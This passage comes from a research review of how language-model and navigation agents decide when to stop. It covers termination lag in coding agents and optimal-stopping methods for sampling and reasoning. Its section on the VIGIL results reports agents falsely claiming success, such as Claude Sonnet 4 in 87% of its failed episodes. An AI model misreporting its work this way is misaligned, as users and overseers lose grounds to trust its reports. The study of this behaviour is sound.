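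An agent can have a small gap between W and B and still report unreliably, just as it can have a small gap between OSR and SR and still stop poorly. Claude Sonnet 4's gap is only four points, but it claimed success in 87% of the episodes it failed. The gap doesn't count these false claims because W and B are both 0 whenever the task is unfinished, whatever the agent reports.

For the ten models that Chen and colleagues studied most closely, 65% to 88% of false claims of success came when the agent had made no measurable progress. The researchers suggest that the model may have misjudged the situation, or may have reported success to end the task when it had no better action to take. The second explanation would resemble the "quitting" of an earlier object-search agent. Correct reports came soon after the agent first met the condition for success, on average within 0.9 to 1.9 steps.

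B also depends on whether a model follows the required format. RoboBrain2.5-4B scored 94.4% on W and zero on B in the tasks about an object's state, because it reported only "success" or "fail", never "open" or "closed". Its zero therefore doesn't show that it misjudged the object's state.

Letting a model reason at length before it acts can change how it stops. With this setting off, Qwen3-VL-32B failed to report in 42.3% of the episodes in which it had met the condition. With the setting on, that fell to 6.8%. The model also met the condition less often (30.7%, down from 39.2%), but its B score rose from 18.9% to 26.4%. Chen and colleagues made this comparison for only one of their ten main models and don't know what caused the change.

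### When agents learn that a move has failed

Some agents may fail to report only because they waste steps pushing against furniture. Chen and colleagues tested this by adding two yes-or-no signals after each action, one for a blocked path and one for an object out of reach. Neither signal indicated whether the task was complete. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

| Model | W | B | False reports | No report |
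|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +13.9 | +13.0 | −9.2 | −4.6 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | +12.1 | +12.6 | −4.6 | −8.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | +4.5 | +2.3 | −3.6 | +3.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +2.7 | +0.9 | −23.0 | +8.5 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | −0.6 | +1.5 | −4.0 | +0.7 |

The signals helped Gemini 3.1 Pro and Doubao-Seed-1.8 complete more tasks, and B rose about as much as W. Claude Sonnet 4 made far fewer false reports, but it replaced few of them with correct reports. It also took more steps per episode and ran out of steps more often.

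InternVL3.5-38B hit obstacles less often, about 7 times per episode instead of 12, but completed no more tasks, so the experiment can't show whether completing more would change this model's reports. Fewer collisions were not enough to make it report the tasks it had already completed. Similarly, the Touchdown agent still stopped wrongly in most tasks when it had perfect directions.

### Coding agents that finish early and stop late

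In *Termination Lag*, Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026) studied the same question in software, using agents on SWE-bench, a family of benchmarks in which an agent fixes a reported problem in a real software project. The agent ends by submitting a *patch*, the set of its changes to the code, and the evaluator then runs tests that the agent never sees. They saved the patch after every step and tested each distinct version later, so their measurements could not influence the agent.

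If F is the first step at which the patch passes and S is the last step of the run, then

termination lag = S − F

share of the run after the first correct patch = (S − F) / S.

An agent whose patch first passes at step 30 of a 48-step run has a lag of 18 steps, or 37.5% of the run. The next table covers the study's core settings, which are two openly available models on two versions of the benchmark. Each number is the median over solved runs, so subtracting one column from another doesn't give the exact median lag.

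| Model and benchmark | First correct patch | Last step | Lag | Share of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, Verified | 30 | 48 | 16 | 35% |
| Qwen3-Coder, Multilingual | 34 | 54 | 18 | 37% |
| Laguna-XS.2, Verified | 38 | 95 | 57 | 60% |
| Laguna-XS.2, Multilingual | 50 | 108 | 56 | 54% |

Two commercial models finished sooner but had similar shares on the Verified version, 54% for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 36% for GPT-6 Luna. The agents spent most of the extra steps running tests and other checks (48% to 63%) or reading code (15% to 29%).

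Technically, an agent that already has a correct patch misses a stop at every further step it takes. This usually does little harm, because running a test doesn't change the patch, whereas a robot sent to the kitchen will leave it if it keeps walking. Across the settings where Cim and colleagues tracked this, the agent kept its correct patch to the end in 61% to 96% of the runs that reached one. In another 3% to 31%, it broke the patch and then repaired it. In the remaining 1% to 8%, the run ended with a broken patch.

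### What a perfect stop would gain

Cim and colleagues calculated what would happen if an oracle stopped each run at its first correct patch. Like OSR in navigation, this oracle is applied to finished runs, so it can't improve a run that ended before producing a correct patch.

The oracle would save a median of 35% to 60% of the steps in solved runs in the core settings, but it would add few solved tasks. Laguna-XS.2 solved 48.0% of the Multilingual tasks, and 8% of its runs that had reached a correct patch ended with a broken one. With the oracle, it would have solved about 52% (48.0/0.92). Qwen3-Coder would gain less than half a point on Verified. A similar oracle adds 8.9 points for AlphaNav. Missed stops therefore mostly waste time and computation in coding agents, whereas navigation agents also fail tasks because of them.

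Nobody has measured how much these coding agents would gain from a prospective oracle, which would make them continue after a wrong submission. Such an oracle could matter more, because more than half of Qwen3-Coder's runs on Verified never reached a correct patch, and in some of those runs the agent may have submitted too early.

The lag also overstates the waste. The agent can't see the tests that will decide its score, so some checking is clearly worthwhile. On Verified, Qwen3-Coder's first edit was correct in 82% of the runs that ever reached a correct patch, but fewer than half of its runs reached one. If it had always submitted its first edit, its success rate would have fallen from 43.8% to about 36%. Laguna-XS.2's success rate on Multilingual would have fallen from 48% to about 25%.

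How many more steps are worthwhile depends on what each step costs. The benchmark's score includes no penalty for extra steps, so the agent is like a house seller who pays no fee for further offers. Its only reason to stop before the budget runs out is that further edits might break a good patch. Someone paying for the computation would want it to stop sooner.

Cim and colleagues did not try to determine which checks the agents could have skipped. A first test run after an edit can reveal a mistake, but repeating the same test on unchanged code adds little, like a robot taking five nearly identical pictures from one spot. A patch can also pass the benchmark's tests and still have a fault they don't cover. If a later check leads the agent to fix that fault, the step still counts as lag.

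### Claiming that the task is done

Language-model agents also stop too early or fail to stop when they should, though the best navigation models now make far fewer of these mistakes than AlphaNav. The new problem is that language-model agents can also falsely report success. A user can see that a robot in the dining room has stopped in the wrong place, but an agent's claim of success gives the user a reason not to check.

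VIGIL's counts show how far a user could trust an agent's claim of success. Excluding tasks that ask about an object's state, Gemini 3.1 Pro claimed success correctly 451 times and falsely 225 times, so about two thirds of its claims were true. For Claude Sonnet 4, only about one in five was true. InternVL3.5-38B's claims were about as reliable as Gemini's, at 68%, even though its B score was less than a third as high. It rarely claimed success, whether or not it had succeeded.

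In the 18 navigation failures of Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model, only one closing message claimed success. Two said that the agent had not reached the goal, and 15 said that it couldn't confirm it had arrived. The difference from VIGIL may come from the format as much as from the model, because VIGIL requires a fixed status, while these agents could word their closing messages freely.

Opus 5.5 stopped despite its doubts. In all five cases where it followed roughly the right route but stopped at the wrong point, it had at least 380 of its 500 actions left. Since extra steps don't lower SR, an agent unsure of its position should have used some of those actions to check. Its doubts could still warn a user, but only if the model expresses them less often when it has succeeded. Zhou and colleagues reported the closing messages only for failed episodes, so we can't tell from their results whether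 this is the case.

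## Which earlier remedies work for language-model agents?

Most of the earlier remedies for stopping too early or too late now have versions for language models. The clearest gains come from methods based on optimal stopping theory, but these decide when to stop sampling answers or reasoning about an answer, which is easier than deciding whether a task is finished.

### When to stop drawing answers

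A program can often get a better answer from a language model by sampling several answers, scoring each with a *reward model*, which predicts how good people would find it, and keeping the best. Sampling a fixed number wastes computation when an early answer is already good. If each sample instead counts as a fixed deduction from the final score, this is Weitzman's problem with identical boxes, and the program should stop once its best score exceeds the reservation price.

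But nobody knows the distribution of scores for a new prompt. Kalayci and colleagues therefore estimate the reservation price from the scores seen so far. They add a safety margin so that the program is more likely to sample for too long than to stop too soon, because once it stops it can't correct its estimate.

The margin can lead to many extra draws. Suppose scores follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, and 0.05 is deducted for each answer drawn. The true reservation price is ln(1/0.05), or 3.0, and one answer in 20 exceeds it. The largest margin in Kalayci and colleagues' formula raises the estimated mean by half, which raises the reservation price to 5.1. Only about one answer in 160 exceeds that. In practice, they treat the confidence level behind the margin as an adjustable setting. On two collections of prompts, their method achieved the same average reward as drawing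 a fixed number of answers, with 15% to 35% fewer draws.

*BEACON* (Wan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the scores follow a bell curve with an unknown mean and spread. Its program estimates both from three answers and updates the estimates after each new one. It stops once the expected gain from continuing is no more than the penalty for generating another answer. If the scores are close together, it stops early, because another answer is unlikely to be much better. The table shows average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks, with at most 32 answers per problem.

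| Model | One answer | Best of 32 | BEACON | Answers BEACON drew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 20.0% | 33.4% | 32.8% | 15.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.0% | 55.2% | 54.0% | 6.5 |
| Grok-3-Mini | 89.0% | 95.5% | 94.8% | 5.0 |

With Qwen2.5-7B, BEACON kept about 90% of the improvement while drawing a fifth as many answers. A small fixed number of draws might achieve some of the same saving, because the first few draws usually bring most of the gain. BEACON can also take longer than drawing a fixed 32 answers, because those can be drawn in parallel, while BEACON needs each answer's score before it decides whether to draw another.

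Without a reward model, a program can submit the answer that the language model gives most often. *Optimal Bayesian Stopping for Efficient Inference of Consistent LLM Answers* (Huang, Ma and Zhou, 2026) stops sampling once the leading answer has a chosen probability, such as 95%, of being the model's most likely one. With only two possible answers, this is Wald's test. If the model gives its usual answer 80% of the time, the program stops when one answer is three ahead, as the kitchen robot did with its refrigerator detector. At 60%, the lead has to be eight.

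The method needs a rough estimate of how concentrated the model's answers are, which Huang and colleagues get from earlier attempts at similar problems. With many possible answers, the exact calculation is too slow, so they keep just three counts, one each for the leading answer, the runner-up and all the others combined. They prove that this takes no more samples than the exact calculation as the required confidence approaches 100%. But the method finds the model's most common answer, which can still be wrong.

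Repeated sampling suits the theory unusually well because each answer has a score and takes a known amount of compute, the draws are independent, and the program can return to any earlier answer without more compute. Its main weakness is that a stopping rule can be optimal for the reward model's scores and still lead to an answer that people would reject.

### When to stop reasoning

A reasoning model can keep adding to its chain of steps after it has found the solution. Ehab, El Gadarri and colleagues (2026), in *OS-Pruner*, add a small network that decides after each paragraph whether the model should answer now. The payoff for stopping is

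payoff = A − λL,

where A is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, L is the number of tokens written so far, and λ is the price of a token. The tokens already written cost the same either way, so the model should answer when

chance of being correct now ≥ continuation value,

where the continuation value subtracts only the cost of tokens still to come. With λ at 0.00001, writing 1,000 more tokens pays only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than one percentage point.

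Many other methods stop when the estimated chance of being correct passes a fixed threshold. Suppose two chains each have a 30% chance of being correct now. One is 500 tokens away from the solution, and the other will run for another 10,000 tokens and then fail. With the same penalty per token, continuing is worth 0.995 for the first chain and −0.1 for the second, but a fixed threshold gives the same decision for both. Ehab and colleagues prove that the best rule can achieve arbitrarily many times the reward of the best fixed threshold. Their proof assumes that the rule can tell the two kinds of chain apart.

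They avoided the missing-data problem as option pricing does. They let an unmodified model finish its reasoning on about 40,000 mathematics problems, then cut each chain of reasoning off after every paragraph and forced an answer. During training, the network output a probability of stopping, as Becker and colleagues' network did for options. When the penalty per token was low, the network tended to get stuck on never stopping, so the researchers started with a higher penalty and lowered it in stages.

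| Model and benchmark | Accuracy before and after | Tokens before and after | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B, GSM8K (easy) | 88.7% → 88.0% | 1,219 → 496 | 59% |
| DeepSeek 7B, MATH-500 (medium) | 77.4% → 78.1% | 3,377 → 1,325 | 61% |
| DeepSeek 7B, AIME (hard) | 48.0% → 47.1% | 9,873 → 9,190 | 7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, GSM8K | 93.4% → 92.7% | 278 → 223 | 20% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, MATH-500 | 92.3% → 89.4% | 1,126 → 728 | 35% |
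| GPT-OSS-20B, AIME | 67.5% → 66.0% | 6,001 → 5,617 | 6% |

The savings are large on easier problems and small on hard ones, where the extra reasoning is often useful. For each model, the table shows the penalty per token that gave the best combined score for accuracy and length. Choosing the penalty this way can greatly reduce accuracy. With a third model, already trained to reason briefly, the selected rule halved the tokens on AIME but lowered accuracy from 44.4% to 36.9%.

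Ehab and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict whether the current answer was correct, and stopped once the prediction reached a fixed threshold. On MATH-500 with the DeepSeek model, this method used 2,247 tokens and reached 76.9% accuracy, so comparing values did help. But they tried only thresholds from 0.7 to 0.9, and a lower threshold might have saved more tokens.

A stopping method also has to keep the model from starting to reason again. In the main tests, the researchers made each model fill in a final answer with no further reasoning. When they let the models write their answers freely, the two 7B models often resumed reasoning in the answer section.

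*Same Beliefs, Different Policies* (Ni, Abulkhanov and colleagues, 2026) independently confirmed that the method saves tokens, using a smaller model and five mathematics benchmarks that the stopping network had not trained on. The method saved 45% of tokens when accuracy could fall by one percentage point. When accuracy could not fall at all, it saved 26% on average, but results varied widely between training runs.

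OS-Pruner needs a new training run for each token price. Ni and colleagues' own method, BELT, avoids this by predicting four things that don't depend on the price: whether the current answer is correct, whether the final answer will be correct, whether a correct answer will be available at any later point, and whether the current answer matches the final one. A new price requires only refitting a simple rule that weighs these predictions. In the same test, BELT saved 41% of tokens with no loss of accuracy. Ni and colleagues also report that the predictor, trained only on mathematics, transferred to coding problems and to an agent's thinking between moves in text-based games.

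### Training a separate stopping decision

*Learning to Stop* gave its street agent a separate network to decide when to stop. *CaRT* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2025) does something similar for a simulated medical interview, in which one model questions a patient and another makes the diagnosis. A third model reads the conversation after each answer and decides whether to end the questioning.

The stopping model's training examples come in pairs. The researchers looked for a question and answer that raised the diagnosing model's success rate by at least 50%, and labelled the conversation at that point "terminate". To make the second example, they replaced only this last exchange with a less useful one that left the success rate below 30%, and labelled the result "continue". GPT-4o wrote an explanation for each label, and the stopping model learned to write an explanation before its decision.

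In CaRT's medical pairs, both conversations have the same length, so only the content can explain their different labels. This prevents the model from learning to stop based on length, a shortcut that had also worked for navigation agents on routes of similar length. A model trained on ordinary examples became more likely to stop as the conversation grew longer, whatever the patient had said. The model trained on the pairs was most likely to stop just after an answer that made the diagnosis much easier.

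For the same average number of questions, CaRT led to more correct diagnoses than asking a fixed number every time, while ordinary training gave little or no improvement over that fixed rule. On skin conditions, which were absent from the training data, CaRT's advantage was smaller, and the model with ordinary training did worse than the fixed rule.

The evidence that the written explanations help is weaker than the evidence for the pairs. On 102 test conversations, a version trained without explanations made the right decision 85% of the time, compared with 66% for the full method. Liu and colleagues argue that explanations help the model generalize. A simple classifier applied to the models' internal states was right 77% of the time for the full method and 65% without explanations, but it was tested on only about 30 conversations, too few to show which version is better.

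CaRT also improved accuracy on contest mathematics while using fewer tokens. For this task, the "continue" example in each pair is an earlier part of the same chain of reasoning, so it is always shorter than the other example. Length could therefore still be a clue to whether to stop.

Oh and Lee (2026), in *Adaptive Stopping of Streamed Reasoning for Language Model Agents*, present StreamStop, which decides how long an agent should think before each action. A small model reads the agent's reasoning every 16 tokens, and a trained stopping component chooses between waiting and stopping. To create the training data, Oh and Lee let the agent finish its reasoning and recorded its action. They then asked for an action after every 16 tokens of the same reasoning. Stopping at checkpoint t earns

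γᵗ × yₜ,

where yₜ is 1 if the action at that point matches the one after full reasoning, and 0 otherwise. With γ at 0.99, waiting another ten checkpoints pays only if it multiplies the chance of a match by more than 1.106 (1/0.99¹⁰), for example from 80% to above 88.5%.

The table shows results with Qwen3.8-27B in WebShop, where an agent shops for a described product, and ScienceWorld, where it carries out simple science tasks. The last row for each benchmark shows the most successful of six fixed limits on reasoning.

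| Benchmark and method | Success | Reasoning tokens per episode |
|---|---|---|
| WebShop, full reasoning | 43.0% | 5,945 |
| WebShop, StreamStop | 42.8% | 3,464 |
| WebShop, best fixed limit | 39.0% | 3,348 |
| ScienceWorld, full reasoning | 52.1% | 45,380 |
| ScienceWorld, StreamStop | 49.2% | 21,665 |
| ScienceWorld, best fixed limit | 50.1% | 12,562 |

On WebShop, StreamStop used 42% fewer tokens with almost no change in success, and it beat a fixed limit that used a similar number of tokens. On ScienceWorld, a fixed limit did about as well as StreamStop with far fewer tokens. Adaptive stopping therefore isn't always better than a well-chosen fixed limit.

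StreamStop ends the agent's thinking but not the task. The agent then acts, sees the result and starts to think again, and it still decides whether to buy a product and finish. Because the training rewards agreement with full reasoning, StreamStop would also learn to reproduce a premature purchase sooner if full reasoning led to one. Oh and Lee reduced this risk by training only on successful episodes, but they did not design their method to correct the agent's decision to end a task.

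### A rule the agent cannot ignore

An agent can fail to stop even when it judges the evidence correctly. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* by giving agents a search tool that could break without warning. The agents had eight actions to answer a factual question. When the tool broke, it returned paragraphs about unrelated subjects. In some episodes it recovered after one to three failures, so giving up on the tool at the first useless result would have been a mistake.

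To measure whether an agent recognized useless results separately from whether it stopped searching, the researchers copied the conversation after each search and asked the agent on the copy whether the result was useful. This exchange stayed out of the original conversation, so it could not influence the agent's next action. Every model whose judgments they recorded called at least 97% of a broken tool's results useless. But after five such judgments in a row, five of the seven agents in the main comparison stopped to answer on at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered only one of 284 questions at that point. When the researchers forced it to answer, it was right on 114.

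An agent might stop at the right time by chance, so the study also tested what its stopping depended on. For example, two agents may each have made four searches and judged the latest result useless, but one has seen only useless results while the other saw something useful earlier. An agent that stops because useless results have piled up should stop more often in the first case, whereas one that goes by the number of searches should stop equally often in both. All four openly available models stopped slightly less often in the first case, by 0.02 to 0.11.

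A negative difference could mean that agents sensibly answer once they have useful evidence. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran an analysis that separated the effect of useful evidence from the effect of useless results. In the three smaller models, each additional useless result made stopping one or two percentage points less likely.

The researchers then tried several remedies. They put a stopping rule in the prompt, telling the agent to answer after five useless results in a row. They also told the agent its budget and showed how much remained. Finally, they had the surrounding program enforce the rule by removing every action except answering. The table shows average success over six patterns of tool failure.

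| Model | No help | Rule in the prompt | Budget stated | Rule enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.2% | 20.6% | 32.8% | 23.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.3% | 26.7% | 31.2% | 32.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 44.8% | 43.9% | 46.4% | 47.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 50.9% | 52.6% | 58.1% | 57.2% |

No model did as well with the rule in its prompt as with the enforced rule. Two of the models did better when told their budget than under the enforced rule, but for a different reason. With the budget stated, the three smaller models mostly waited until their last action to answer. When the researchers doubled the budget to 16 actions, these models waited until the sixteenth, roughly doubling their searches of a broken tool without answering more questions correctly. The enforced rule stopped them at the same point under both budgets.

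STOPWATCH addressed the reverse problem in object search, where agents mainly lacked information. Zhang and colleagues' agents already had the information but did not act on it. Even writing a running count of useless results into the conversation did not make the three smaller models stop based on that count.

Newer models may need less help deciding when to stop. Claude Sonnet 5 was the only model that partly based its stopping on the evidence without any prompting, but it still used up its budget on 45% of the questions where the enforced rule would have made it answer. With a permanently broken tool, the rule raised its success from 40% to 51%, though over all six patterns the gain on 100 questions was too small to distinguish from chance.

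How well the rule works depends on its threshold. Zhang and colleagues chose a threshold of five using practice questions, in a setting where tools that recovered did so after at most three failures. If a tool takes longer, the rule can make the agent give up just before the tool recovers. The failures were also artificial, whereas real tools often return material that looks relevant. In harder tests, which used paragraphs on the right topic, the agents recognized useless results less reliably but still rarely stopped after five in a row.

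### Ending an option inside a language model

*Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Shen and Henderson, 2026) applies option-critic with a deliberation cost inside the model. Each layer of a mixture-of-experts model contains many small networks, called experts, and uses only a few for each token. gpt-oss-20b has 32 experts per layer and uses four at a time, but it switches experts so often that all 32 have to stay in fast memory.

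Shen and Henderson restrict each layer to a set of 16 experts, which they treat as the option. At each token, a small controller decides whether to end the option and choose another set. Ending an option changes only which experts the layer may use. The model continues the same sentence and task, and it decides separately when to produce the end-of-sequence token.

The deliberation cost has a physical meaning here, because each change to the set of experts may require loading some from slower memory. The training reward measures how closely the model's output matches that of the original model. On 200 mathematics problems, a deliberation cost of 0.02 made the set change at 4.1% of tokens instead of 58.6%, and accuracy fell from 71.5% to 64.0%. Permanently keeping the 16 most-used experts gave an accuracy of 53.5%, so choosing when to switch added about ten points.

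A higher switching penalty removed most of that benefit. At 0.04, the set changed at only 1.2% of tokens, and accuracy was 55.0%, hardly better than with the permanent set. This is close to the collapse in which one option takes over the whole task. The sets also need to be large enough, since accuracy fell to 27.5% with only eight experts per set, even at the lowest penalty.

This is a promising use of learned termination, because switching has a real downside that the task reward doesn't include. But it isn't evidence that an agent could use the same method to determine when its work is complete.

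### Where the analogy breaks down

Most of these methods depend on scoring the result at every possible stopping point. In navigation, the evaluator measures the distance to the goal, and on a mathematics problem it compares the answer with the correct one. A request to improve a report or investigate a complaint has no comparable measure. Two careful people could disagree about whether the work is done, which leaves no precise way to define a missed or premature stop. This limitation is inferred from how the methods work, since none of these studies tested them on tasks without an agreed standard of success.

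An agent's extra steps can also change the world. A program that draws another answer keeps all the earlier ones, but an agent that edits a file may damage work that was already correct. Cim and colleagues measured this in coding agents, which sometimes broke a correct patch. Saving a copy after each step would protect against that, but it can't undo a payment or an email, so an extra step of that kind could do much more harm than wasting tokens. These studies didn't test this last point, because their agents worked in simulations, with search tools or on copies of code.

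Training data is also harder to collect when an agent can make irreversible changes. Ehab and colleagues could go back to any paragraph of the model's reasoning and force an answer, because reasoning changes nothing outside the model. To do the same for an agent that changes accounts, researchers would need a faithful copy of the whole system at every step.

Further work can also be valuable, and studies have measured its value for coding agents' later edits and for OS-Pruner's reasoning on hard problems. But an agent can't tell from these measurements how much checking is enough for a new task.

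People also rarely tell an agent the penalty for continuing, although no study here counted how often they do. Stating the penalty may not be enough either. Zhang and colleagues told agents that each search carried a penalty of 0.05 and a correct answer a reward of 1. The three smaller models still waited until the deadline and did no better than when they were told only the budget. Qwen3-32B's decisions began to reflect its own judgments, but only partly.

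In that experiment, stopping would have been better even if searches were free, so the price of searching was not the main obstacle. After five useless results, the smaller models were right 15% to 17% of the time if they answered at once and at most 7% of the time if they continued.

Stopping is often less final for a language-model agent than for a navigation agent. A user who receives half a report can ask for the rest, and the agent can continue from the earlier conversation and files. Stopping then resembles the end of an option in hierarchical reinforcement learning, with the user as the higher-level policy that chooses what to do next. An unsure agent might therefore do better to stop and ask than to continue, particularly if its next step could do damage.

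This is also an argument rather than a measured result, because these benchmarks score the agent's first stop and include no user who could reply. How much harm a premature stop does would depend on whether someone notices it. An agent that stops in the first minute of an overnight job wastes the night, and if an agent falsely reports success, the user may never ask it to continue.
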